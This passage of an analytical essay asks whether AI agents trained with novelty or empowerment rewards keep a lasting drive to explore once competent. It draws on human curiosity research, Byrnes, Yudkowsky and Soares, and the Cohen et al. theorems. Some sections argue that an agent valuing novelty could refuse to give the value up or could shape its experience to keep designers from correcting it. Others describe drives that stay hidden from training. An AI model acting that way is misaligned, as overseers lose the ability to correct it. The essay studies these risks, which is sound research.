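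Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) compared curiosity directly with hunger in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*. Participants who had not eaten for a while watched short videos of magic tricks and looked at pictures of food. They rated how much they wanted to know how each trick worked or to eat each item. A wheel of fortune then showed their odds of winning a lottery, which ranged from 16.7 to 83.3 per cent, and they chose whether to gamble. Those who gambled and won might get to see the secret or eat the food after the session. Those who lost expected an electric shock, whose strength they had already felt.

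In the first experiment, the 32 participants accepted fewer gambles as the risk of a shock rose. At any given risk, they accepted more when they were more curious. Each step up on the rating scale used in the analysis multiplied the odds of accepting by about 3.2 for magic tricks and 3.1 for food.

To test whether curiosity made people too optimistic about the wheel, Lau and colleagues asked another 29 people to estimate their chances before deciding. They found no sign that curiosity affected the estimates, so the participants seem to have understood the risk and taken it anyway. A further 61 people did the task in a brain scanner, about half of them with trivia questions instead of magic tricks. Curiosity again made them more willing to gamble, though the wish for food had a stronger effect in this group. Lau and colleagues suggest that the participants had become hungrier while preparing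 for the scan.

When participants accepted a gamble, the scans showed more activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards. The pattern was much the same for knowledge and for food, which fits the idea that the brain treats answers as a kind of reward. But Lau and colleagues caution that the striatum has other functions too, so the participants' choices are better evidence of a drive than the scans.

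Bennett and colleagues found that people bought useless news about a lottery in 44 per cent of trials overall, but less often as the price rose. In *When knowledge hurts*, stronger pain likewise reduced the wish to know. People in that experiment were also keener to learn the result when the expected winnings were larger or the two possible prizes were further apart, even though they couldn't use the news. In ordinary life, news about a large sum is usually more useful than news about a small one. Human curiosity may respond to signs that information tends to be valuable, and so persist even when the information has no value.

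It is less clear whether people make sacrifices for information because they like learning or because they dislike not knowing. Lau and colleagues favour the view that the prospect of knowledge attracts people as food does. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* found that people were more curious but less happy when the outcome of a lottery was harder to predict, so curiosity may partly be a wish to end an unpleasant state.

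Curiosity about a particular thing tends to wear off. Nagel reports that people are usually most curious about trivia questions when they are moderately confident of the answer, and less curious when they are almost sure or have no idea. Infants similarly look away from events that are too predictable or too complex for them. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* reports two studies in which people left alone to think could give themselves electric shocks. A smaller proportion did so in the study that let them try the shocks beforehand, perhaps because they were no longer curious.

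Human curiosity fades separately for each topic, much as the count bonus fades separately for each lever. Someone who has mastered a subject may find its basics dull and still want to know what is in a sealed envelope. Losing interest in familiar things is therefore weak evidence that the drive itself has faded.

### Curiosity across the lifespan

The fading view would gain more support if people became less curious in general as they grew up and gained competence. Many experiments find that children explore more than adults. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* that the unusually long, protected human childhood lets people search broadly before they have to pursue practical goals. Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023) liken development, in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, to a family of search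 methods that use random variation to find good solutions, often reducing that variation as the search goes on.

The early part of this pattern is disputed. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* cites research in which random exploration decreased between ages four and nine, but also research in which older children explored more broadly and younger ones tended to repeat themselves.

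People can also explore less as they age without losing the drive to explore. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* points out that children know less than adults and have longer to use what they discover. Information is therefore worth more to children, so even someone who explored purely for strategic reasons would explore less with age.

Under the earlier definition of a drive, a person can explore less with age while the drive stays the same. Suppose that d, the extra value a person gives to novelty or knowledge itself, stays at 1 throughout life, while the practical value of trying some new activity falls from 5 to 2. If trying it means giving up something worth 4, the person will try it when young, when its total value is 6, but not when old, when its total value is 3. At any age, the person will still give up something worth 0.5 for news that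 has no practical use.

Whatley, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity across the adult lifespan*, measured curiosity in 1,218 Americans aged 20 to 84. They measured general curiosity with a questionnaire, which included statements such as "I enjoy exploring new ideas", and asked participants how much they wanted to know the answers to 63 trivia questions. General curiosity was slightly lower in older people, with a correlation of −0.18. The fitted difference between people 60 years apart was only about 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Curiosity about the trivia answers was slightly higher in older people, with a correlation of 0.16, although an exploratory analysis suggested that it was lowest in middle age.

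Whatley and colleagues suggest that older people become more curious about specific questions because they have more knowledge to connect them with. If so, competence might sometimes increase curiosity. But the older participants guessed fewer answers correctly and were less confident in their guesses, which doesn't fully fit this explanation. The study also compared different people at different ages, so some of the differences may come from generation rather than age.

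*Curiosity and surprise differentially affect memory depending on age* found evidence that average general curiosity was unrelated to age, but its results for curiosity about particular questions were inconclusive.

These results count against the idea that curiosity disappears in competent adults. They are less informative about whether adults will still give something up to satisfy it, because giving a high rating on a questionnaire requires no sacrifice. A better test would offer useless information at several prices, as Bennett and colleagues did, and compare how much people of different ages would pay.

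### Two ways to compare training with evolution

Even if human curiosity is a lifelong drive, it isn't obvious what corresponds to it in an artificial agent. Singh and colleagues describe two nested searches. Over many generations, evolution finds primary rewards that are useful across many environments. Within one life, an animal learns what is valuable in its own surroundings, as a child born with hunger learns where the kitchen is.

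Training usually involves only the inner search. The designer writes the reward, and gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights that improve the results. This adjusts the policy directly, so it doesn't have to build a second reward system inside the network.

In this comparison, the designer corresponds to evolution and a novelty bonus in the training code corresponds to human curiosity. Deleting the bonus after training therefore removes the counterpart of the curiosity that lasts in people. The agent keeps something more like a secondary reward, a learned tendency to value whatever used to earn the bonus. Like other secondary rewards, that tendency should die out if it lowers the task reward and the agent keeps learning.

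The counter-reply depends on a different comparison, in which training corresponds to evolution and the agent's working lifetime corresponds to an animal's. The comparison fits best when the agent keeps learning while in use and training has shaped what it finds rewarding. Zheng and colleagues' learned rewards come close, since only the reward carried over from one lifetime to the next. Most meta-reinforcement learning instead adjusts the agent's whole way of learning, and can directly produce a strategy for exploring, as it did in Mikulik and colleagues' networks.

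Some of the reasons evolution relied on rewards may not apply to training. Genes can't contain a map of the place where an animal will be born, but a network's weights can carry much of what it learned earlier into every new situation. A rat can't understand the goal of leaving many descendants, but a capable artificial agent may understand its designers' goal and judge whether information is worth the effort of getting it.

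People can also make such judgements, yet they are still curious, so the ability to plan evidently doesn't remove an earlier drive. Curiosity may have survived because it still does people more good than harm, or because evolution works slowly. Training can change a network much faster, but it will have little effect on a drive that hardly ever lowers the reward.

The precedent also looks less general when compared with other species. According to *The elaboration of exploratory play*, humans explore more than other animals and will give up more for the opportunity. Other primates, including long-lived ones such as orangutans, are far less curious in the wild and far more wary of anything new. All of them have limited brains, so being a bounded learner doesn't guarantee a strong drive to explore. The strength of the drive must depend greatly on how dangerous exploring is and how much the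 animal gains from it. Harlow's monkeys, who were given a harmless puzzle, may have shown much more curiosity than they would have in a forest.

### Copying and shared experience

Critics of the precedent argue that curiosity helps animals learn because each generation starts with very little knowledge, a problem networks often don't have. A kitten has to practise pouncing because an adult cat's skill can't be copied into its brain, and if it put off practising until adulthood it would starve. A robot cat could start with the weights of an experienced one and adapt only to small differences in its own body, so it would have little need to play.

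The same argument applies to curiosity. Exploring benefits an animal only if its surroundings contain something it can learn but couldn't have inherited. The animal must also be able to remember and use what it finds, and live long enough to make up for what it lost by exploring. Selection doesn't favour curiosity where any of these conditions is missing. Networks can do without some of them by sharing weights and experience, practising in simulations and learning from records of what people have already tried.

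Suppose a thousand copies of the agent with levers A and B each have one pull left, and B is either good for all of them or bad for all of them. A copy on its own should choose A, as before. But if the copies act in turn and share what they learn, the first pull of B can guide the other 999. By the earlier formula, the information is then worth 0.2 × 999, or about 200, while trying B still lowers the first copy's expected payoff by only 0.1.

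So sharing makes exploration much more valuable to the group, but 999 of the copies never have to explore, because the designer could assign the first pull to one copy. In a harder problem, the group could explore widely even if each copy pursued only one guess about how the world works. Each copy could act on a different guess, and all of them could then adopt whichever had worked best.

This is a good reason to doubt that agents will need curiosity in the way animals do, but they may still have it. A designer may give every copy the same novelty bonus if that is easier, even if a better-coordinated group could manage without one.

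### Agents that keep learning

Agents that keep learning after deployment face some of the same conditions that make curiosity worthwhile for animals. For example, an assistant that works for one company for several years has to find out how that company's systems work, and it may not be able to learn this from other copies of itself because the information is confidential. The systems keep changing, so its original training goes out of date. It can also remember what it finds and has years to use it.

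These conditions make information valuable, which favours a strategy of exploring and a drive to explore equally. They favour a drive specifically when the benefit comes too late for the agent to connect it with the exploring, as with the rats and their toys. The assistant might understand a fault next year because it looked through an unfamiliar database today. If its own learning only takes account of what happens within a few days of an action, it will never discover that looking was worthwhile.

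An outer training process that evaluated an AI assistant over its whole working life could measure the long-term benefit of exploration, and might then select agents that simply like finding things out. This would be close to how evolution selects on the results of whole lifetimes. But running thousands of agents for years to compare them would be slow and expensive. If developers train on shorter tasks instead, training can't credit exploration that helps only years later, and a lasting taste for it would have to come from somewhere else, such as an exploration bonus that the designer leaves on.

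The human precedent therefore supports a conditional form of premise 3. When an outer process shapes what a learner finds rewarding, and the learner must then discover for itself things whose benefits are distant, it can develop a drive to explore that outlasts its mastery of any one task. Such a drive might be limited, since people in these experiments took real risks to satisfy their curiosity but bought less information as the price rose. The precedent gives much weaker grounds for expecting even a limited drive in an agent whose policy was trained directly and whose copies share what they learn.

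## Whether exploration fades once an agent is competent

An agent might acquire a drive to explore during training and lose it before deployment. The fading view relies on something like this, but "fading" can mean four different things, and not all of them contradict premise 3.

| Kind of fading | What happens | Does the agent still inspect something new but useless? |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | Nothing around the agent is unfamiliar any more | Yes |
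| Withdrawal | The designer reduces or removes the exploration bonus | Perhaps, depending on what the agent has learned |
| Correction | Further training removes the drive because exploring costs task reward | No |
| Replacement | The agent exchanges its drive for a calculation of what information is worth | No |

In familiar surroundings, an agent that has run out of new things to explore can look like one that has lost its drive to explore. A warehouse robot that has worked in the same building for a year may ignore the shelves for either reason. If it has only run out of new things, it will inspect a sealed crate beside its route, even when it knows the crate has nothing to do with its work. A count bonus, which rewards an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, shrinks because the agent runs out of new things, though this can make it seem obvious that the drive itself fades.

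### Doing the work of curiosity by calculation

A capable agent may have no use for a drive to explore, because it can get the same benefits by reasoning. Soares argues this in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* by separating three things people call curiosity: a pleasure that people value for its own sake, the drive that evolution used to make animals investigate, and the investigating itself, which means noticing a surprise and attending to it until one can explain it. An agent with a difficult goal probably has to investigate, but it may do so without having the drive or valuing the pleasure.

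Soares makes the same point about survival. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once a truck has hit it, so it has a reason to reject any plan that involves walking in front of trucks, even if it doesn't fear death. Soares claims only that a mind could work this way, and allows that a real AI might still develop something vaguely like a human instinct.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, the essay that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It*. They respond to people who hope that a superintelligent AI would have to share the human delight in discovery, and would therefore be good for humanity. In their view, this hope rests on a false choice between delighting in discovery and never investigating anything. They think such an AI would most likely do what curiosity does in people by calculating the value of information.

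Nobody can calculate the benefit of a discovery before knowing what it is. Yudkowsky and Soares address this with a policy of checking things like odd patches of dirt. An agent could base the policy on how often such checks had been useful and revise it as results came in.

They also think that human curiosity is badly aimed. It evolved long before science, and students often find the physics of lightning duller than stories about Thor, although the physics is far more useful. An agent that calculates what is worth learning could turn to a new subject as soon as the subject became valuable, and it would waste no time on useless puzzles. It could also stop exploring completely. The cheesecake eater in their example would know that people find it boring to repeat one recipe endlessly, but this would give it no reason to try another.

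Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example in which even the ideal learner stops exploring with its question unanswered. At every step the agent can take a safe action that pays ½ or a doubtful one. The doubtful action pays nothing until some unknown moment, and 1 at every step from then on. At the start, the agent thinks there is an even chance that this moment will never come and a one-in-four chance that it has already come. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.9. On a scale where a steady ½ is worth 0.5, trying the doubtful action once at the start is worth

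0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so some exploring is worthwhile. Now suppose the agent tries the doubtful action at step 100 and gets nothing. It then puts the chance that the action will ever pay at only 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most

1/103 × 1 + 102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, and waiting doesn't raise it. The agent therefore never tries again, even though it still estimates about a one per cent chance that it could double its reward. An agent that also valued each look at more than 0.5 would keep trying forever.

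These arguments give considerable support to the view that the drive to explore fades. An agent that can calculate what information is worth doesn't need the drive and performs the task better without it. Training tends to keep whatever performs better, and an agent that understood itself might drop the drive on its own. The learned rewards that switched off once the agent had found its goal show that the drive can fade in practice, at least in small worlds.

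In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. They also say that language models may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. They expect any such instinct to look very different from human curiosity, which is enough for their question of whether an AI would share human pleasures. But premise 3 doesn't require the instinct to resemble a human one, and an alien instinct could still be a drive to explore.

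### Switching the bonus off

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts part of the counter-reply and part of the fading view. His essay *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, discusses how someone might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the range of human abilities, on the same plan as the brain. He divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that doesn't. Among other things, the small part sends rewards to the large part. In a machine, programmers would write the counterpart of the small part, including the reward function.

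Byrnes expects that this reward function will have to include curiosity, and that the learning algorithms "just won't work" without it. His evidence is that people seem to have an innate curiosity drive and that machine learning has relied on similar rewards in hard cases such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. But he calls the need for curiosity "a bootstrapping issue". A system that starts out knowing nothing about the world or itself can't know that investigating things tends to be worthwhile, so the reward has to steer it towards investigating.

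Byrnes thinks designers can probably turn off an AGI's curiosity drive eventually, because a knowledgeable AGI can explore without it. He imagines one that is trying to invent a better solar cell. It may look for new information and even for surprises, just as a curious person would, because it has learned from experience that this is an effective way to invent things.

A commenter on Soares's post draws a different conclusion from the same problem. The commenter grants that a superintelligent mind could arrive at curious behaviour by planning, but argues that something has to make it that intelligent first. The commenter thinks curiosity drives are very effective at this, and so expects powerful minds to have them unless designers make a considerable effort to avoid it. Byrnes's account of early training supports the part of this argument about how a mind becomes intelligent, but not the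 idea that the drive will be permanent.

Byrnes also gives designers a practical reason to limit the drive. Curiosity alone has no particular direction, so an AGI might spend eternity finding patterns in the shapes of clouds, or in a simple program it runs internally, and ignore people and technology. He suggests adding a reward for attending to things like human language, and this reward too may be necessary only at first.

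It is unclear how a designer would know when to withdraw the exploration bonus, since an agent may be past the bootstrapping stage in one field and a beginner in another. A fixed schedule can also end exploration too soon. Cohen and colleagues point out that an ε-greedy agent that steadily reduces its random moves may never discover features that appear only at longer and longer intervals. Designers who worry about this may leave a small bonus in place.

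Withdrawing the bonus also doesn't directly change what the agent has already learned to value. In an earlier essay, *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes explains that the reward function can respond only to what its code measures, while the agent's value function judges plans in terms of the agent's own concepts. A curiosity reward could therefore lead the agent to value something more specific. Byrnes wonders whether an AGI might come to love making up and solving ever harder maths problems, though he thinks it is very hard to predict what it would love. An agent that had come to love maths problems would still love them when the designer deleted the curiosity reward.

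In this model the agent keeps learning while people use it. Withdrawing the reward would therefore correct the agent, provided that it still worked on the problems often enough to discover the reward was gone and didn't interfere with the learning.

### A world too large to learn

An agent can stop exploring for lack of novelty only if it can run out of new things. According to the big-world hypothesis, it can't, because the world is always bigger than the agent. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a small agent in a much bigger world. The agent can't store everything, so to perform well it has to take in the right information, keep some of it and discard the rest.

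An agent that discards information can keep finding novelty in an environment that never changes. Suppose it inspects a building of 10,000 rooms one after another and can remember only the last 100. By the time it returns to a room, the room is unfamiliar again. A drive to seek whatever the agent doesn't recognise would therefore never run out, although a bonus based on visit counts would still fade if the training code kept a complete log of visits.

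Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to make the hypothesis precise in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the environment as an unlimited computation and the agent as a program that runs inside it. They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule about their eight neighbours. Certain patterns of cells can carry out any computation, so a pattern could in principle be an agent. However large the agent grows, the grid around it is larger. They prove that any such agent has limited capacity, and they construct a setting in which any agent that stops learning falls short of the best it could do.

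This result depends on how they score the agent, so it doesn't refute the fading view in general. Their measure, interactivity, is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex yet predictable from its past experience. In their experiments, they measure it as how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, compared with a copy that has stopped learning. By definition, an agent that stops learning gains nothing on this measure. The proof therefore doesn't apply to an agent with an ordinary task, such as keeping a warehouse in order, which might do well with what it already knows.

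Lewandowski and colleagues relate interactivity to earlier intrinsic rewards, and an agent that maximises it looks for experiences that are new but learnable. Their result suggests that such an agent would never run out of things to explore, but it is weaker evidence that every agent has to keep exploring. Even an agent with this goal may fail to keep exploring. In their experiments, standard nonlinear deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while simpler linear networks sustained more of it as they grew. A drive to keep learning might therefore have less effect over time simply because the network becomes worse at learning.

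A defender of the counter-reply can also argue that competent agents are still bounded. If Sorg's conjecture is right, special rewards lose their advantage only when an agent's limits disappear, and in a big world an agent always has limits. But some limits don't affect how well an agent does its task. The worm-eating bird gained nothing from the recency reward once it could plan eight steps ahead, even though it couldn't plan a hundred. A very capable agent's remaining limits may not affect its performance either.

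An agent has better reason to keep exploring when its world keeps changing. Imagine a delivery robot whose usual route takes 20 minutes. An older route takes 24, but each day there is a 1 per cent chance that the city permanently repairs the old road, cutting that trip to 10 minutes. The robot can find out only by going that way. Each check before the repair wastes 4 minutes, and each day the repair goes unnoticed wastes 10. The best fixed schedule is to check every nine days, which loses about 83 minutes on average before the robot discovers the repair.

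Now suppose the robot has a liking for neglected routes that happens to send it down the old road every sixth day. It loses about 90 minutes on average, only 7 more than with the best interval. This is far better than never checking, so training would put little pressure on the robot to lose its liking. In a city that never repairs the road, the same liking wastes 4 minutes every six days forever. Change therefore makes exploration more useful, which favours a strategy, but it also makes the time lost to a drive small enough that training may not correct it.

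An agent can adapt to some changes without exploring. If the robot's usual route closes, the robot will learn this by driving along it. So the need to keep learning, which is what researchers on continual learning usually have in mind, is not quite the same as a need to keep seeking what is new.

### Agents that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about agents that can never entirely stop exploring. These agents have a property known as strong asymptotic optimality. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, their expected future reward gets arbitrarily close, over time, to the best still obtainable from their current situation. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because an agent that has fallen into a pit counts as optimal if no other agent could do better from inside the pit.

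The theorem also assumes that, in the real environment, the agent can't reach a point from which it will collect almost the maximum reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent may still get a reward of 1 now and then, even infinitely often.

The theorem is that, under these conditions, every event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. Roughly, an event is inaccessible when the agent will never again have a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than negligible probability. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the agent's destruction, concluding that the agent will either be destroyed by something it does or become unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it had no means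 of destroying itself.

The proof depends on the claim that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has pressed a certain button ten times and will never press it again, though it keeps having the chance. An environment could match everything the agent has seen and still give the maximum reward forever after an eleventh press. The agent would never discover this and would fall short forever, which would violate the guarantee. It must therefore press an eleventh time, and then a twelfth for the same reason.

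The same holds for any course of action that the agent can repeatedly recognise as possible. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is about 37 per cent over 100 tries and about 0.004 per cent over 1,000. The No Heaven assumption is necessary because an agent already sure of almost the maximum reward would lose almost nothing by leaving the button alone. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker theorem for agents that need only come close to the best possible performance on average over time.

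One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. An agent with the guarantee would eventually have to jump to find out.

The theorem doesn't show that a competent agent explores often. An agent that explored only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would explore just 20 times in its first million steps, yet it would never stop exploring. Agents with proven guarantees of this kind explore less and less. Two of them seek information directly whenever they expect to learn enough, and they do so less often over time because their initial uncertainty leaves only a finite amount to learn.

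The theorem also doesn't show that competence requires endless exploration, because an agent can be competent without the guarantee. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world and maximises expected reward, doesn't have it. AIXI may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable in light of their theorem. They propose a weaker guarantee and an agent called Mentee that meets it. Mentee explores only by letting a mentor, who might be human, choose its actions, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

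So the theorem is a strong argument against designing agents to be eventually optimal in every possible world, but a weak argument for premise 3, since ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. An agent can also meet the weaker guarantee of being close to optimal on average over time without having a drive. Thompson sampling, for example, meets it without any reward for information.

### Whether an agent would give up its own drive

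Whether an agent replaces its exploration drive depends on whether it wants to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that even an AI with a basic curiosity drive "might well choose to replace it" with a more efficient calculation. They reason that the AI's resources are finite, so it can get more of whatever else it wants by not wasting them. They compare it to a chess player, who will probably play better by protecting pawns when this helps to win than by becoming emotionally attached to them.

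However, another argument in the same essay suggests that a drive for novelty could last. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It understands that if it altered itself to pursue happiness, it would be glad of the change afterwards, but it refuses because it judges the change by what it wants now and foresees fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that values novelty for its own sake should refuse to become indifferent to it, because it foresees encountering fewer new things.

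Suppose that with its drive the AI would get 90 from its task and 20 from novelty, by its own present standards. If it replaced the drive with calculation, it would get 100 from the task and 2 from novelty it came across along the way. An AI that counts both would keep the drive, because the total is 110 with it and 102 without it. If it counted only the task, it would get rid of the drive to get 100 instead of 90.

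The answer then depends on whether the agent judges its plans partly by their novelty or only has an impulse towards novelty that interferes with them. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a drive from whatever in a mind endorses it, and they expect pressure towards efficiency only where the AI doesn't otherwise prefer its present way of pursuing information. Their prediction is plausible if novelty is only an impulse, but it seems wrong if the agent values novelty, because an agent that already weighs novelty correctly against its other values gains nothing by its own standards from dropping it.

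Byrnes expects AGIs to have conflicting desires, as people do, and thinks one desire may end up suppressing the others. He likes eating candy, for example, but also wants to be healthy. He writes that he would strongly consider making candy less tasty if he could edit his own brain. Since he can't, he might throw out all his candy when he isn't hungry. It would be hard to predict which desire would win in an AGI, so a liking for novelty might either lose to the desire to do the task or suppress it.

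An agent that values novelty might fully understand that its designers had wanted only a training aid, and still see no reason to give the value up. A commenter on Soares's post says that evolution gave people their aversion to death because it helped them reproduce, but that having a million offspring wouldn't make him content to die. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes quotes a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive and explain that they created humanity but made a mistake. They had meant people to eat their own children, so they apologise and offer to install the missing gene, which nobody would accept, however good the aliens' proof.

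Such an agent would also have a reason to prevent its designers from changing it. People often manage their own future desires, for instance by leaving a phone across the room to keep working. Byrnes argues that an AGI that understood how rewards changed its values could similarly arrange its experience to protect its current values. For example, it could avoid situations where it would learn that novelty no longer brought reward. This takes considerable self-knowledge and foresight, so a drive in a simple network has no such protection.

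### The silent drive

A drive can also go uncorrected without any planning by the agent. Training changes a network based on its behavior during training, so it can't correct a drive that doesn't affect that behavior. If a fraction p of training episodes contain something new and useless, and inspecting it reduces task reward by c, then a drive to inspect new things reduces reward by an average of p × c per episode. With p at 0.1 and c at 0.4, the average loss is 0.04. As the agent gets to know its surroundings, p falls, and once nothing is new, the drive no longer reduces reward.

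At that point the agent does its task perfectly and never wanders off, but it still has the drive to explore. Training can no longer correct the drive because nothing new is left to trigger it, and the designer could reasonably conclude that exploration has faded. If someone then moves the agent to a place where half of all episodes contain something new and useless, it will lose 0.2 per episode.

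An agent's drive to explore could seem to fade during training and then return in a new environment. Suppose early training makes a network approach whatever it predicts badly, because doing so led to reward or a bonus. As training continues, its predictions improve until nothing in the training environment attracts it. In an unfamiliar building, its predictions fail again and the attraction returns. This could happen without the agent planning to conceal the drive or being aware of it.

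A strong drive to explore may even leave few chances for training to weaken it. If a training world contains 50 useless objects, each can be new to the agent only once. An agent that inspects them all in its first hundred episodes loses a little reward 50 times. After that, no new objects are left, so the agent receives no more penalties that could weaken the drive, however long training lasts.

This argument is about what could happen, and it has gaps. The drive has to last through the period when new things are becoming scarce but still turn up, and each useless detour reduces the agent's reward. Networks also don't store every tendency separately, so later training on other tasks may accidentally weaken an unused one. Many training methods also steadily shrink a network's weights, which could gradually erase whatever the network isn't using.

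The argument hardly applies to agents that judge novelty by a memory that is cleared after every episode, as is common in meta-reinforcement learning. The same useless object is new to such an agent each time. Inspecting it lowers reward in every episode, so training can keep correcting the behavior. The silent drive is more plausible when the network's weights determine what counts as familiar, since weights carry over from one episode to the next.

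The existing evidence bears on the argument only indirectly. Byrnes points out that many value functions can fit an agent's entire reward history and still differ in new situations, but this point is also theoretical. The agent that kept collecting surplus keys is closer to an experimental case, but its preference had been useful throughout training, whereas a dormant drive would have to survive a long period in which it had no effect.

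By contrast, Lange and Sprekeler's networks learned not to explore where exploring didn't help, and so did agents with Zheng and colleagues' learned reward. In both cases, though, training kept presenting situations in which exploring was a mistake. These results show that training can correct needless exploration when such situations arise, a point already included in the argument for lasting drives.

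A more direct test would adapt the earlier one, in which experimenters remove a novelty bonus and count detours to new but useless objects. After losing the bonus, one group of agents would keep training in a closed world where nothing new appeared. The other would train for just as long with a steady supply of new but useless objects. If drives can persist when nothing triggers them, the closed-world group should then make more detours than the other group in an unfamiliar building.

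A positive result would also suggest a remedy: designers could keep adding new but useless things to an agent's environment long after it had mastered its task, so that a drive to explore would keep reducing its reward. Training on a wide range of tasks may already do some of this, if much of what is new in those tasks is irrelevant.

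## What a lasting drive to explore would add to the worry

Even if training leaves an agent with a drive to explore that persists once the agent is competent, the argument still needs premise 4 to connect that drive to harmful conduct. A cleaning robot that stops to inspect every new object in the house would be slow, but it need not resist being turned off or acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, as Omohundro's chess robot would.

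### Confirming a thesis and predicting a drive

People who see a warning in the designers' practice of rewarding novelty and control may mean that it confirms instrumental convergence, or that trained agents may end up with drives nobody wanted. The sample-efficiency reply is an objection to both claims, but the counter-reply supports only the claim about unwanted drives.

Instrumental convergence is about what agents work out by planning, whereas the liking for new things in the counter-reply is left over from training. Evidence of such a liking can even weaken the case for convergence. If an agent searches a building because it likes new rooms, its search is no longer evidence that it reasoned that exploring would serve some other goal.

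The difference also affects how the behaviour can be stopped. An agent that needs to know where the exits are will stop searching if someone gives it a floor plan, but an agent that likes new rooms will keep looking. However, if a designer managed to remove that liking, it would stay gone, and the agent could still do its task. A reason that comes from planning can't be removed this way, because the agent will find it again the next time it plans.

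The counter-reply restores a little of the case for convergence. Both claims assume that information helps with a very wide range of tasks, and the designers' practice is some evidence that it does, at least for learners that start out ignorant. But Bostrom's thesis is about what capable agents will pursue, and a beginner's needs are a poor guide to that, because what helps a beginner may be of little use to an agent that has already learned.

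Premise 4 assumes instrumental convergence, so anyone who doubts that thesis has a reason to doubt the premise too. A liking for novelty doesn't include a wish for computing power or for staying switched on, but an agent that could plan would have reasons to want both, since it could discover more with better equipment and more time. The most alarming form of the argument needs the convergence thesis to explain why a drive to explore would lead an agent to seek computing power or try to stay switched on, so the argument can't also be evidence for the thesis.

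### From curiosity to control

The counter-reply fits curiosity best, because premise 1 says that learners need to explore. Designers also reward skill, for instance when an agent gets better at reaching positions it has chosen for itself, and the argument extends fairly well to these rewards. Practice gives a learner experience it would otherwise lack, and the benefit may come too late for the learner to connect it with the practice, as with the young rats and their toys. The reward for any one skill fades as the agent masters it, so a lasting drive would be a liking for learning new skills, which is close to curiosity.

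Control is a harder case. The usual measure of it, empowerment, is defined for a state s as

E(s) = max over ω of I(S′; A | s)

where A is the agent's action, S′ is the state that follows and ω is a way of choosing actions, given as a probability for each. I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the action reveals about the next state. Suppose an agent has two buttons and each lights its own lamp. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because the action settles which of two things happens. If each button lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, empowerment drops to about 0.53 bits. If the lamps light at random, it is zero.

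Mantiuk and colleagues rewarded two kinds of agent for empowerment. The simpler one, which received its position and direction as input, stayed where it had started. The formula for empowerment suggests that it had nothing to gain by leaving. It could move forward, turn left or turn right, and on firm ground these three actions have three different results, which gives an empowerment of log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. Hardly any square offers more. The agent's model also began by treating every outcome of an untried action as equally likely, so unfamiliar squares seemed to offer no control.

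The other agent, Dreamer, had to learn from images both how to represent the grid and how it worked. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too much computation, so the experimenters estimated it as if the agent chose its actions at random. Dreamer explored all of its starting room but never got through the gap between the walls and the lava to the rest of the grid.

A reward for control worked better when Mantiuk and colleagues combined it with the reward for information gain. The simpler agent then explored most of the grid and avoided the slippery ice once it had learned that it couldn't control what happened there. It made more discoveries per death than with information gain alone. Dreamer showed a weaker version of the same pattern. A reward for control may therefore be useful to learners in dangerous places, but it is a poor exploration heuristic by itself, and premise 1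 gives little reason to think that every bounded learner needs it.

This is a problem for the counter-reply, because the argument is weakest for a liking for control, which would probably last longer than curiosity. Empowerment doesn't depend on how often the agent has visited a place, so a familiar room would be worth as much to the agent as ever, while a count bonus for the same room would have shrunk to almost nothing.

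The control in these experiments also extends only one step ahead. Over a longer period, what gives an agent control depends on where it will be. A spare battery helps a delivery drone on a long route but only adds weight on a short one. An agent trained with the one-step reward might come to like firm ground, but that is very different from wanting money or authority.

The claim that an agent would value resources needs a separate argument. An agent might come to value them because so many tasks reward acquiring them, as Ngo and colleagues suggest, but this could also happen to an agent that learned everything from demonstrations and never explored. Exploring works against self-preservation. Mantiuk and colleagues' agents died more often when they sought information, and Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that never stops trying things will either destroy itself or become unable to.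 A planning agent that liked novelty might want to survive in order to find more of it, but that would be another case of instrumental convergence.

### How much harm the drive would do

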